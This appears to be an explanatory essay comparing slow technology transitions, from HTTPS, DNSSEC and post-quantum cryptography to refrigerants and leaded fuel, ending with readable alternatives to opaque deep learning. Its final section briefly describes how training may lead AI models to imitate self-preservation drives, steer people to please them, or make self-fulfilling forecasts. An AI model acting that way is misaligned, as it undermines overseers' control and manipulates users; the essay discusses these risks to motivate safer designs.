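SSH solved Bob's problem by storing a server's key the first time someone connects to it and warning them if the key later changes. An attacker who interferes with the first connection can still succeed, but people mostly connect to machines they have used before.

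Secure file transfer was less successful, even though FTP, the usual protocol for moving files, exposed passwords just as Telnet did. Rosasco and Larochelle found that the several secure alternatives often did not work with one another and that none offered a useful new feature. A stolen FTP password also tended to harm only its owner, so administrators had less reason to insist on a change.

A technology that succeeds within organizations does not always spread beyond them. Companies bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices, then found they could also fax other companies. IPsec, a protocol for encrypting any internet traffic, did not spread this way. Companies used it to let employees connect to the office from home, but a private connection to one employer's server was no use to anyone else.

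### How the web moved to HTTPS

Web users visit far more strangers' computers than SSH users do, so HTTPS relies on certificate authorities. These organizations check who controls a website and issue it a certificate for its key. The browser can then verify that it has reached the real site and encrypt the connection.

In 2006 an HTTPS certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and somebody had to install it by hand. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use HTTPS, but blogs and newspapers saw little reason to pay for it, and the requirement did not bring in enough sites for adoption to spread on its own. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates for server authentication, while .com alone had 40 million registered names.

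Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, removed most of that cost. Its certificates are free, and software on the web server obtains them as follows:

1. The server asks for a certificate for a domain, such as example.com.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code, which the server puts at a particular address on its site.
3. Let's Encrypt looks up that address. If the code is there, whoever asked for the certificate evidently controls the site.
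4. Let's Encrypt issues a certificate, and the software renews it before it expires.

An earlier blog post, *The overengineering and non-deployment of SSL/TLS*, had proposed a very similar check. The idea was not hard to come up with, but a free service needed funding, which Mozilla, Cisco and other sponsors provided.

Browser makers meanwhile gave site owners reasons to leave HTTP. In 2016 Chrome stopped letting HTTP pages ask for a visitor's location. Browsers supported the faster HTTP/2 protocol only over encrypted connections. In July 2018 Chrome began to label every HTTP page "Not secure". Even site owners who didn't care about encryption might want a faster site, or worry about how customers would react to the label.

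Google reported in October 2025 that HTTPS's share of page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95–99% by about 2020. The share has hardly risen since. Free certificates, the warnings and the lost features all arrived within a few years, so these figures don't show how much of the rise was due to free certificates. They were probably necessary for small sites, since a warning would have been much harder to justify if avoiding it had cost hundreds of dollars.

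Unlike other protocols, HTTPS also let a site protect nearly all its visitors the day it switched, because browsers had supported it since the 1990s.

### Why DNSSEC and IPv6 have been slow

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. An attacker who forges its answers can send visitors to a fake site. DNSSEC, standardized in 2005, adds signatures to prevent this. The operator of the root, at the top of the directory, signs the key for .com. The operator of .com signs the key for example.com, whose owner signs the site's address. A computer that knows the root's key can check each signature in turn.

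A site gets this protection only if every level above it is signed and somebody checks the signatures for the visitor. *ss2DNS* (2024) notes that the root and most top-level domains, such as .com, are signed. But *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) reports that adoption is still below 10%, twenty-one years after the standard, and attributes this partly to collective action problems.

Those who would have to pay for DNSSEC often don't benefit from it. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate that signing would double or triple the network capacity a registry (the operator of a top-level domain) needs to answer requests. The registry would get no obvious benefit. Registrars, which sell domain names to the public, compete on price and add support only if customers ask. In *Why are some protocols hard to deploy?*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, one participant couldn't find a cheap, reliable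 registrar that supported DNSSEC. Another replied that an administrator could set up SSH in minutes without anyone's help.

An operator's mistake with DNSSEC signatures can also make a site unreachable for computers that check the signatures. Many users could not reach the messaging service Slack in 2021 after it tried to introduce DNSSEC.

The success of HTTPS has further weakened the case for DNSSEC. An attacker who sends a visitor to a fake bank site still needs a certificate for the real bank's name, or the browser will display a warning. Certificate authorities themselves use DNS to check who controls a site, so an attacker who can deceive the authority may still get a certificate. This danger is real, but few site owners would spend money to prevent it.

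Registries in Sweden and the Netherlands helped increase signing by giving discounts for signed domains, and more than half of the domains under .se and .nl are now signed. A small discount was enough because large hosting companies could automate the signing and collect the discount on hundreds of thousands of domains.

IPv6 replaces the part of TCP/IP that gives every computer an address. Its main purpose is to supply more addresses, since the old version, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion. Engineers published the first IPv6 standard in 1995, and in late 2025 nearly half of Google's users connected over it.

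This is much better than DNSSEC has done, but slow for something the internet supposedly needed in order to grow. A computer with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. An organization that adopts IPv6 therefore has to keep IPv4 running or pay for equipment that translates between them, and it saves nothing on IPv4 until nearly everyone else has moved. In the meantime, it can avoid the shortage of IPv4 addresses by putting many devices behind one shared address, as most home routers do, or by buying spare addresses from others.

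Mobile phone companies were among the quickest to adopt IPv6. They had millions of new customers and too few IPv4 addresses, and they could choose the phones and network equipment. The firm that paid for the switch was also the one with the problem it solved, which is rarely true of DNSSEC.

### Attacks that bring back the old version

Running old and new versions side by side makes a gradual switch possible. When a browser connects to a site, it sends a list of the versions it supports of TLS, the encryption protocol inside HTTPS. The server picks the newest version both support, so either can upgrade first without losing contact with the other.

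But an attacker who controls the connection, perhaps by running a Wi-Fi hotspot, can take advantage of this. In a downgrade attack, the attacker makes two computers use an old version with a known flaw, although both support a better one. Google researchers published an example called POODLE in 2014:

1. The browser tries to connect with a modern version of TLS, and the attacker blocks the attempt.
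2. The browser treats the failure as a sign that the server is old, and tries again with earlier versions. The attacker keeps blocking until it reaches SSL 3.0, from 1996.
3. The attacker makes the browser send many slightly different requests. A flaw in SSL 3.0 lets the attacker work out a secret in them one character at a time, with about 256 requests for each.

That secret can be the cookie that keeps someone logged in to a bank. Very few sites still needed SSL 3.0 by then, but browsers supported it for them, which put everyone else at risk.

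An attacker can sometimes avoid encryption. People used to type a bank's name without "https", so the browser first asked for an HTTP page and the bank redirected it to the secure one. Ozment and Schechter pointed out in 2006 that this redirect was insecure. An attacker could intercept it, talk to the bank over HTTPS while keeping the customer on HTTP, and read everything they sent each other. Since 2012, sites have been able to tell browsers to use only HTTPS for future connections. As with SSH, the first visit is still exposed, so browsers also come with a built-in list of sites that must use HTTPS.

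The surest defense is to remove the old version, but if a page stops working in Firefox and still opens in Chrome, people will blame Firefox. So in October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced together that they would drop TLS 1.0 (1999) and TLS 1.1 (2006) in the first half of 2020. Only about 0.5% of Chrome's HTTPS connections still used them.

The few remaining sites still delayed the change. Mozilla removed the old versions from Firefox in March 2020 but quickly restored them because some government sites with information about COVID-19 still depended on them. It removed them again that summer. The companies could set a deadline because almost every site had already moved. Setting one before most of the work has begun, as the ARPANET's managers did, is only possible for someone who can disconnect the people who ignore it.

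### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Most secure protocols, including HTTPS and SSH, have long relied on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography for digital signatures and for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. A large enough quantum computer could break both kinds of cryptography. Nobody is known to have one, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first standards for post-quantum replacements in 2024.

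Replacing key establishment is more urgent than replacing signatures, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. A message sent in 2028 that has to stay secret until 2040 is at risk if a suitable quantum computer exists by 2035. A forger must have a quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures. This may be why *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order from June, gives federal agencies until 31 December 2030 to move their most important systems to new key establishment, and until the end of 2031 for signatures. The order exempts national security systems from these dates because they have their own rules, and calls for a regulation that would require contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030.

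About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Most users made no decision about this, because a few companies supply the main browsers and deliver a large share of web pages, and they could add the new method to both ends of the connection through automatic updates. If one end lacks it, the two computers use the old method. Replacing digital signatures will take longer because certificate authorities, hardware makers and many others also have to change.

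On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators to find and remove several methods not approved for these networks. It suggested longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change. Eight large technology companies backed the call for speed the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

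The warning caused confusion, partly because two days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. That attack would almost certainly require a quantum computer and a nearly unimaginable amount of computing power, according to *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026). NIST said it remained confident in its standards. Whitehouse confirmed on 3 December that the NSA's warning concerned a separate discovery about algorithms in current use, and that this discovery was new and valid.

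Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. Both companies moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

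Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported before the joint statement that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Most organizations have to take this warning on trust, unlike the scientists who could check the evidence on CFCs. Doing so is less risky than it might seem, because they already needed to replace the same algorithms before quantum computers arrive. If the warning is exaggerated, they will mostly have done that work early.

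Governments and companies have responded at different speeds. Britain kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, but Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional." NIST plans to retire the old algorithms sooner. Google went further, announcing that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop accepting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common elliptic-curve method. Visitors to affected sites will see a full-page warning. Google did not say why it singled out that method. It has no legal power over certificate authorities, but they can't sell certificates that Chrome, the most popular browser, rejects.

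The new algorithms may have to be replaced too. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told Johnson that every round of evaluation so far had eliminated at least one candidate because of newly discovered flaws. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) therefore treats the ability to change algorithms quickly as part of the migration. An organization that builds in this ability now will be able to switch more easily next time. It will also need a quick way to turn off the algorithms it has abandoned, since an attacker can otherwise use a downgrade attack to make its systems use them again.

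## New hazards from the substitutes, and the uses that remained

Cryptographers expect that they will have to replace some of their new algorithms too. Carmakers are already on their second substitute refrigerant for air conditioning. In the early 1990s they replaced CFC-12 with HFC-134a, which spares the ozone layer but warms the climate. They are now replacing HFC-134a with HFO-1234yf, which hardly warms the climate but breaks down into an acid that persists in water.

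### Three generations of refrigerant

The table shows what one kilogram of each gas does after it leaks. TFA is trifluoroacetic acid, the persistent acid.

| Refrigerant | Ozone damage (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) | TFA formed (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,200 | 0 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,960 | 0 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | about 1,500 | 0.07–0.2 |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | less than 1 | about 0.9 |

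HCFC-22 does about a twentieth as much damage to the ozone layer as CFC-12, so governments accepted it as a temporary substitute. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out dates for HCFCs, but developing countries may still make small amounts until 2040.

HFCs had no end date, although their effect on the climate was foreseeable. Andersen and colleagues recall that the scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned in 1975 that CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The Vienna Convention of 1985, the parent treaty of the Montreal Protocol, covered climate as well as ozone. So by 1988, when producers were preparing to make HFC-134a, they had good reason to expect that it would warm the climate too, because it is closely related to CFCs. But they were looking for a substitute that would save the ozone layer, which HFC-134a did.

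In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to limit HFCs. The Kigali Amendment counts HFCs by their warming effect rather than their weight, so a country can start by cutting the ones that cause the most warming. Its limits are percentages of a baseline, which each group of countries calculates from its own past use.

| Countries | First limit | Later limits |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrialized countries | 90% in 2019 | 60% in 2024, 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034, 15% in 2036 |
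| China and most developing countries | 100% in 2024 | 90% in 2029, 70% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 20% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 100% in 2028 | 90% in 2032, 80% in 2037, 70% in 2042, 15% in 2047 |

The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

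### American supermarkets get more time

A 2020 law limits the supply of HFCs in the United States. In 2023 the EPA also set deadlines for new equipment to stop using the HFCs that warm the climate most. It proposed looser rules in October 2025 and adopted most of them in May 2026. Resnick reports in *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff* that most refrigeration deadlines moved back by two to six years. The EPA also removed the deadline for installing home air conditioners that use R-410A, a common blend of HFCs. The agency's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) called the old deadlines "burdensome and unrealistic".

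The EPA expects the delays to add emissions equal to 68.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. It also expects them to save $976 million, mostly for supermarkets, according to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' analyses. That is a saving of about $14 per extra tonne. In 2023 the EPA estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage, so by that estimate the delays cost far more than they save.

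Some of the industry opposed the change. A distributors' association warned that the rule would raise demand for HFCs while the 2020 law was cutting supply (Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*). Manufacturers that have already redesigned their equipment may also want their competitors to face the old deadlines, much as some refiners defended the lead limits. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the rule in court in July (NRDC's *Petition for Review* (2026)).

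### The acid in the rain

HFO-1234yf lasts about 12 days in the air, compared with 14 years for HFC-134a, so it barely affects the climate. But nearly all of it becomes TFA, which rain washes out of the air, and scientists have found no microbes that break TFA down.

*Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid* (Hart, Hossaini and colleagues, 2026) modeled how much trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) came from HCFCs, HFCs and anesthetic gases. The amount reaching the ground each year rose from 6,800 tonnes in 2000 to 21,800 in 2022, for a total of 335,500 tonnes. The model left out HFOs. *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe May Currently See a Greater Influence* (Holland, Adam and colleagues, 2026) compared one of these, HFO-1234yf, with HFC-134a. In 2023 the world emitted 22 times as much HFC-134a as HFO-1234yf, yet the HFO produced between 26 and 75% as much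 TFA. In parts of Europe it probably produced more TFA than HFC-134a did.

Suppose HFO-1234yf replaced all 264,000 tonnes of HFC-134a that leaked in 2023, kilogram for kilogram. This would avoid warming equal to that from about 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. It would also put about 240,000 tonnes of TFA into the environment each year, eleven times the amount Hart and colleagues estimated for 2022.

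Whether that is a good exchange depends on how toxic TFA turns out to be. Hart and colleagues note that present levels are below the known safety thresholds, but few studies have looked at long-term effects. European regulators are considering whether to classify TFA as harmful to reproduction and whether to broadly restrict PFAS, the family of persistent fluorinated chemicals that includes it. The fluorocarbon producers' association, EFCTC (2026), reports that a consultation on the restriction in spring 2026 drew 3,511 comments. If TFA does prove harmful, stopping production will do little about what has already accumulated, because TFA is very hard to remove from water.

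### What replaced the lead in petrol

Refiners used MTBE to replace some of the octane that lead had provided. They used much more of it after 1990, when Congress required petrol in the smoggiest American cities to contain oxygen, which MTBE supplied. MTBE contaminated groundwater when underground tanks leaked. It dissolves in water far more easily than the rest of petrol and breaks down slowly, and some people can taste it at about 20 micrograms per liter. A liter of a typical blend, with 11% MTBE, contains about 80 grams of it, enough for some people to taste in 4 million liters of water.

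In 1996 Santa Monica, California, closed wells that had supplied about half its water because MTBE had contaminated them. California ordered a phase-out of MTBE in 1999, and its ban took effect at the start of 2004. In 2005 Congress dropped the oxygen requirement for reformulated gasoline without giving MTBE producers the protection from lawsuits they wanted, and refiners quickly switched to ethanol. In 2009 a jury ordered ExxonMobil to pay New York City about $105 million for contaminating wells.

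Refiners also got octane from aromatics, the ring-shaped molecules that reformers produce. One of these, benzene, causes leukemia. Regulators could limit benzene without ending reforming, because other aromatics also raise octane. The European Union capped it at 1% of petrol from 2000. In the United States the average was about 1.5% in 1990, and from 2011 the EPA required refiners to average 0.62% but let them trade credits, as it had for lead. The catalytic converters that unleaded petrol made possible also destroy much of the benzene in exhaust.

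### Why small aircraft still burn lead

About 175,000 piston-engined aircraft fly regularly in the United States. In 2023 they burned some 180 million gallons of leaded 100LL fuel, according to the FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). That fuel contained up to 380 tonnes of lead, based on the maximum of about 2.1 grams a gallon. In the early 1970s refiners added more than 200,000 tonnes a year to American road petrol, so more than 99% of the lead is gone. The remaining pollution is concentrated around small airports, where it affects the people who live nearby.

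Aircraft engines run at high power for long periods, and severe knocking can destroy one in flight. Many low-powered engines can use an unleaded fuel such as UL94. High-performance engines need higher-octane fuel to prevent knocking, and they burn a disproportionate share of the fuel. One industry program evaluated 279 experimental fuels and tested nearly 80 unleaded blends in engines, but no unleaded fuel has matched the leaded fuel 100LL in every respect.

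The 2030 target comes from Congress, which gave Alaska until 2032. In summer 2026 the three candidate fuels were at different stages:

- **G100UL**, from General Aviation Modifications, has FAA approval for all spark-ignition airplanes. The company has made more than a million gallons, but only four airports sell it. It has no industry consensus specification, which many distributors and engine makers want before they will accept a fuel.
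- **100R**, from Swift Fuels, got such a specification in September 2025, but the FAA has approved it only for aircraft that could already use UL94. Swift expects more than 300 airports to have it by 2027, according to General Aviation News (2026).
- **UL100**, from LyondellBasell and VP Racing, has a specification only for testing. The FAA expects to finish its evaluation in 2027.

A pilot who fills up with one of these fuels may land at an airport that sells another, and the National Academies report possible safety concerns about mixing the Swift and General Aviation Modifications fuels. Each fuel therefore becomes more useful as more airports sell it. Airports have to keep selling 100LL for now, so adding an unleaded fuel usually means paying for another tank or truck. The FAA plans to let the market choose the fuel. Aero Corner's *The FAA Just Set a Date to End Leaded Fuel* reports that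 Katie Pribyl of the pilots' association AOPA called this plan "probably not realistic" and wants the FAA to help the industry agree on one fuel.

The only company that supplies the lead additive to the United States may end the use of leaded aviation fuel before the FAA or the market does. It has indicated that it will eventually stop making the additive, and pilots could then lose leaded fuel before a replacement is ready for every aircraft.

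### CFCs inside factories

The Montreal Protocol still lets companies use CFCs in some manufacturing processes. DuPont (2022) was using one as a processing aid for a single product. It reported recovering 99.9% of the gas and planned to continue until its supply ran out.

The use of these chemicals as raw materials is a much larger exception. Reimann and colleagues found that factories typically lose 3.6% of the chemicals they use this way, rather than the 0.5% governments had assumed, and that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Losses are therefore about 19 times what they would have been at the 2000 level of use and the assumed leakage rate.

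Part of the growth comes from the substitutes themselves. Manufacturers make many HFOs from carbon tetrachloride, which depletes ozone about as much as CFC-11. They also use HCFCs to make nonstick coatings and a plastic for electric-car batteries. If leakage continues at the present rate, ozone-depleting chlorine over the middle latitudes will return to its 1980 level in about 2073. Cutting leakage to 0.5% would bring that forward to 2066. Factories could do this by containing the raw materials better, without giving them up.

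### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 every country had reported an end to ordinary CFC production. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked CFC-11, but there should have been less to leak each year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues announced that somebody was releasing more. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) describes how scientists traced the gas:

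1. Two networks measured CFC-11 at 13 remote sites. From the concentration and the rate at which the atmosphere destroys the gas, scientists calculated that emissions had risen from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 70,000 in 2014–2018.
2. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded higher levels in passing plumes of pollution. Using wind data, scientists followed the plumes back to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there had roughly doubled, from 7,200 tonnes a year to 15,000.
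3. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, from which factories make CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which they usually make alongside it, rose and fell in the same region. Leaks from old foam could not explain that, so somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

Eastern China accounted for about half of the global increase. Scientists could not locate the rest because large parts of the world have no suitable stations nearby.

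The new CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam. Chinese foam makers told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. After the Chinese government cracked down, emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, and world emissions fell to 52,000 tonnes. The damage to ozone will probably be small, but foam and other products may now hold an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out slowly.

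The episode is evidence that the treaty can correct a violation once someone finds it. It also shows that a ban alone may not keep the old chemical out of use while it is cheaper, even after most of the industry has switched.

### Time bought, or a second lock-in

The first argument for the partial substitutes is that phasing out CFCs benefited the climate. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that the phase-out avoided emissions equal to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010. HFC emissions were equal to about 1.2 billion tonnes in 2020, according to the UN's 2022 assessment. By this measure, HFCs added about a ninth as much harm as the phase-out avoided, without counting the benefit to the ozone layer.

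But HFCs account for only part of the 11 billion tonnes, since most former uses of CFCs ended without any fluorinated substitute. A fairer estimate compares one HFC with its alternatives. The HFC-134a that leaked in 2023 will warm the climate as much as 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the same weight of CFC-12 would have equaled 2.7 billion. HFC-134a therefore avoided 2.3 billion tonnes if CFC-12 was the only other choice, but added nearly 400 million if users could have had hydrocarbons instead.

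Whether HFC-134a was avoidable therefore depends on the product. German manufacturers showed in the 1990s that household refrigerators could run on hydrocarbons, so using HFC-134a in new refrigerators after that was largely avoidable. Carmakers had no comparably tested alternative in 1990, and waiting for one would have meant using CFC-12 for longer.

There is also good evidence of a second lock-in, this time to HFCs. HFC use did not peak until about three decades after the gases came on the market, and American supermarkets won their delay because replacing HFC equipment is expensive. Holland and colleagues expect HFOs to be the main successors partly because they suit existing equipment, so the choice of HFCs still influences what replaces them. MTBE, by contrast, was gone from most American petrol about ten years after Santa Monica closed its wells. Refiners could blend in ethanol instead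 without drivers having to replace their cars.

On balance the partial substitutes were worth using, but governments waited too long to limit HFCs. They set an end date for HCFCs in 1992, before most of the world depended on them. They didn't agree on global limits for HFCs until 2016, when supermarkets, cars and home air conditioners in many countries already used them.

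## What could replace opaque deep learning

Carmakers had to replace HFC-134a because, although it didn't deplete the ozone layer, it warmed the climate. The proposed substitutes for opaque deep learning also differ in which hazard they remove. Some would let people read how a model reaches its results, some would keep a system from developing its own goals, and others would check a system's results without reading the model.

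### Why nobody can read the numbers

A programmer who writes "if the balance is below zero, charge a fee" has a reason for the zero, and a colleague can see what the line does. A deep learning model's behavior comes instead from its weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly one part of the model affects another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of weights, and the largest have trillions.

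Training sets the weights like this:

1. The computer starts with random weights.
2. The model takes in a piece of text and gives each possible next word a probability.
3. The computer measures the error, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.
4. For every weight, the computer works out whether a slightly higher value would have raised or lowered the error, and moves the weight a little in the better direction.

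It repeats steps 2 to 4 on an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights, rewarding the model for giving answers people like or for completing tasks.

Suppose one weight is 0.412, and raising it by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.00002, or 0.02 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.1, the computer lowers the weight by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, to 0.410. The weight has this new value only because it made the error on that text slightly smaller, given the values of all the other weights. Nobody meant it to stand for anything. Companies publish the weights of many models, but people can't tell how a model works by reading them.

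### Opacity and unwanted goals

A system can be easy to read and still optimize for something nobody wanted. For example, a video site might rank clips by the expected minutes watched plus twice the expected number of comments. Anyone can understand that formula, but it will still promote clips that start quarrels.

An opaque system may have no goals in any ordinary sense. A program that checks photographs for skin cancer only labels them. But it might rely on the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles, and nobody would notice until it failed on photographs without rulers.

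LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit that works on safer AI, breaks agency into three parts: what a system can do, to what extent it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. Opacity is a separate property, but it matters to all three because it makes an unwanted goal harder to find.

Small readable models are the only proposed replacements for today's models that have matched the best available systems, and they have done so only at predicting outcomes from tables of data. No readable language model comes close to the leading ones. Mathematical checks and tools for reading existing models are used on the leading models without replacing them, so they reduce those models' abilities little or not at all, but the models stay opaque.

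### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). At the time, people often explained an opaque model by building a second, simpler one that imitated it. If the imitation agrees with the original in 90% of cases, in the other 10% it explains a decision the original did not make. Even where the two agree, they may have used different information. Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models they can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

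One of Rudin's examples is a short set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else they predict no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula, and more complicated machine learning offered no clear benefit. The rules may be unfair, but a defendant can see that they count against young men and challenge that in court.

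Rudin's explanation is that many models often fit the same data about equally well, and when there are many, at least one is likely to be simple. This works for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or prior offenses. It helps much less with pictures, sound or text. A single pixel means nothing, so something first has to turn pixels into meaningful features, and deep learning is the best known method for that.

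#### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a language model itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers, the design behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each part was connected to only a few others.

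They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't require. The remaining parts, called a circuit, were about one-sixteenth the size of the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

The researchers worked out three of these circuits by hand, which took about a day each. The one for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One part responds to any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. A later part finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

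Another circuit counts how deeply one list sits inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 symbols but only 0.05 over 40, which may be too low for the model to recognize the inner list. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Predicting the failure is better evidence of understanding than drawing a plausible diagram, because the prediction could have been wrong.

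A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues call their sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". AI chips are built to multiply full grids of numbers, so setting most weights to zero barely speeds them up. The team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest language models have more than 10,000 times as many. The team also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, as a readable stand-in for it, but those results are preliminary.

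#### Building a model around named concepts

The startup Guide Labs reports a much smaller penalty. In February 2026 it released a language model with 8 billion weights. *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as the first that can trace any word it produces to concepts people understand. A longer technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June.

To make a list of concepts, the company first used software to tag millions of documents and merge the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. The software then labeled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. A layer near the end of Steerling-8B must express its result in terms of these concepts, and each concept adds to or subtracts from the score of every possible next word. Because the list can't cover everything, the layer also has unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself,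 and a remainder for anything neither kind of concept covers.

Suppose the word "bank" gets a score of 6.0. The layer might break this down into 3.1 from a concept for finance, 1.2 from one for rivers, 1.1 from unnamed concepts and 0.6 from the remainder. These parts add up exactly to the score. A user who wants less talk of money can switch off the finance concept without retraining the model, and the score drops to 2.9.

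According to the technical report, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. The concept layer made training slightly less efficient, but this loss did not grow as the models got larger. The layer takes up 4% of the weights, and Guide Labs expects that to fall below 1% in the largest models. These are the company's own figures, and the forecast is for models far larger than any it has trained. The company also compared Steerling-8B with other small models, which are well behind the leading ones.

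A comment in *Steerling-8B*, a forum discussion of the release, makes a more basic objection that because Guide Labs trained the layer to match the labels, the model might produce convincing labels that have little to do with what drives its output. The exact addition answers part of this, since a concept credited with 3.1 does move the score by 3.1. But it doesn't prove that the number labeled "finance" responds only to finance. Most of the model is also an ordinary network that comes before the concept layer, so a user can see that finance contributed 3.1 but not how the network computed that number.

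### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero's proposed replacement, Scientist AI, is aimed mainly at preventing unwanted goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the work. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think current training can produce unwanted goals in two ways. A model that learns to imitate people may also imitate drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for pleasing people may learn to steer them.

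Scientist AI would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its designers want to train it and use it in three stages:

1. **Sorting the data.** Software converts each source into statements and marks most of them as claims. "A newspaper said on Monday that the bank was safe" goes in as a fact about the newspaper. Only direct measurements, proved results and similar evidence go in as facts about the world.
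2. **Prediction.** A neural network learns to estimate probabilities from this fixed set of statements. A second learned model, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements that would support or undermine an answer, and the network estimates how likely those are too.
3. **Release.** Ordinary code decides whether to give out the answer. It withholds any answer that would raise the estimated chance of harm too much.

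Training must never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. If a system is rewarded whenever its forecasts come true and it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the bank fail. Training would then favor alarming forecasts that cause what they predict. A predictor trained only on a fixed set of past data cannot be rewarded this way.

For the release stage, Bengio and colleagues compare the odds of harm with and without the answer, on a logarithmic scale. If the estimated chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 1 in 1,000 with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. A system that limits the rise to 1 would withhold that answer.

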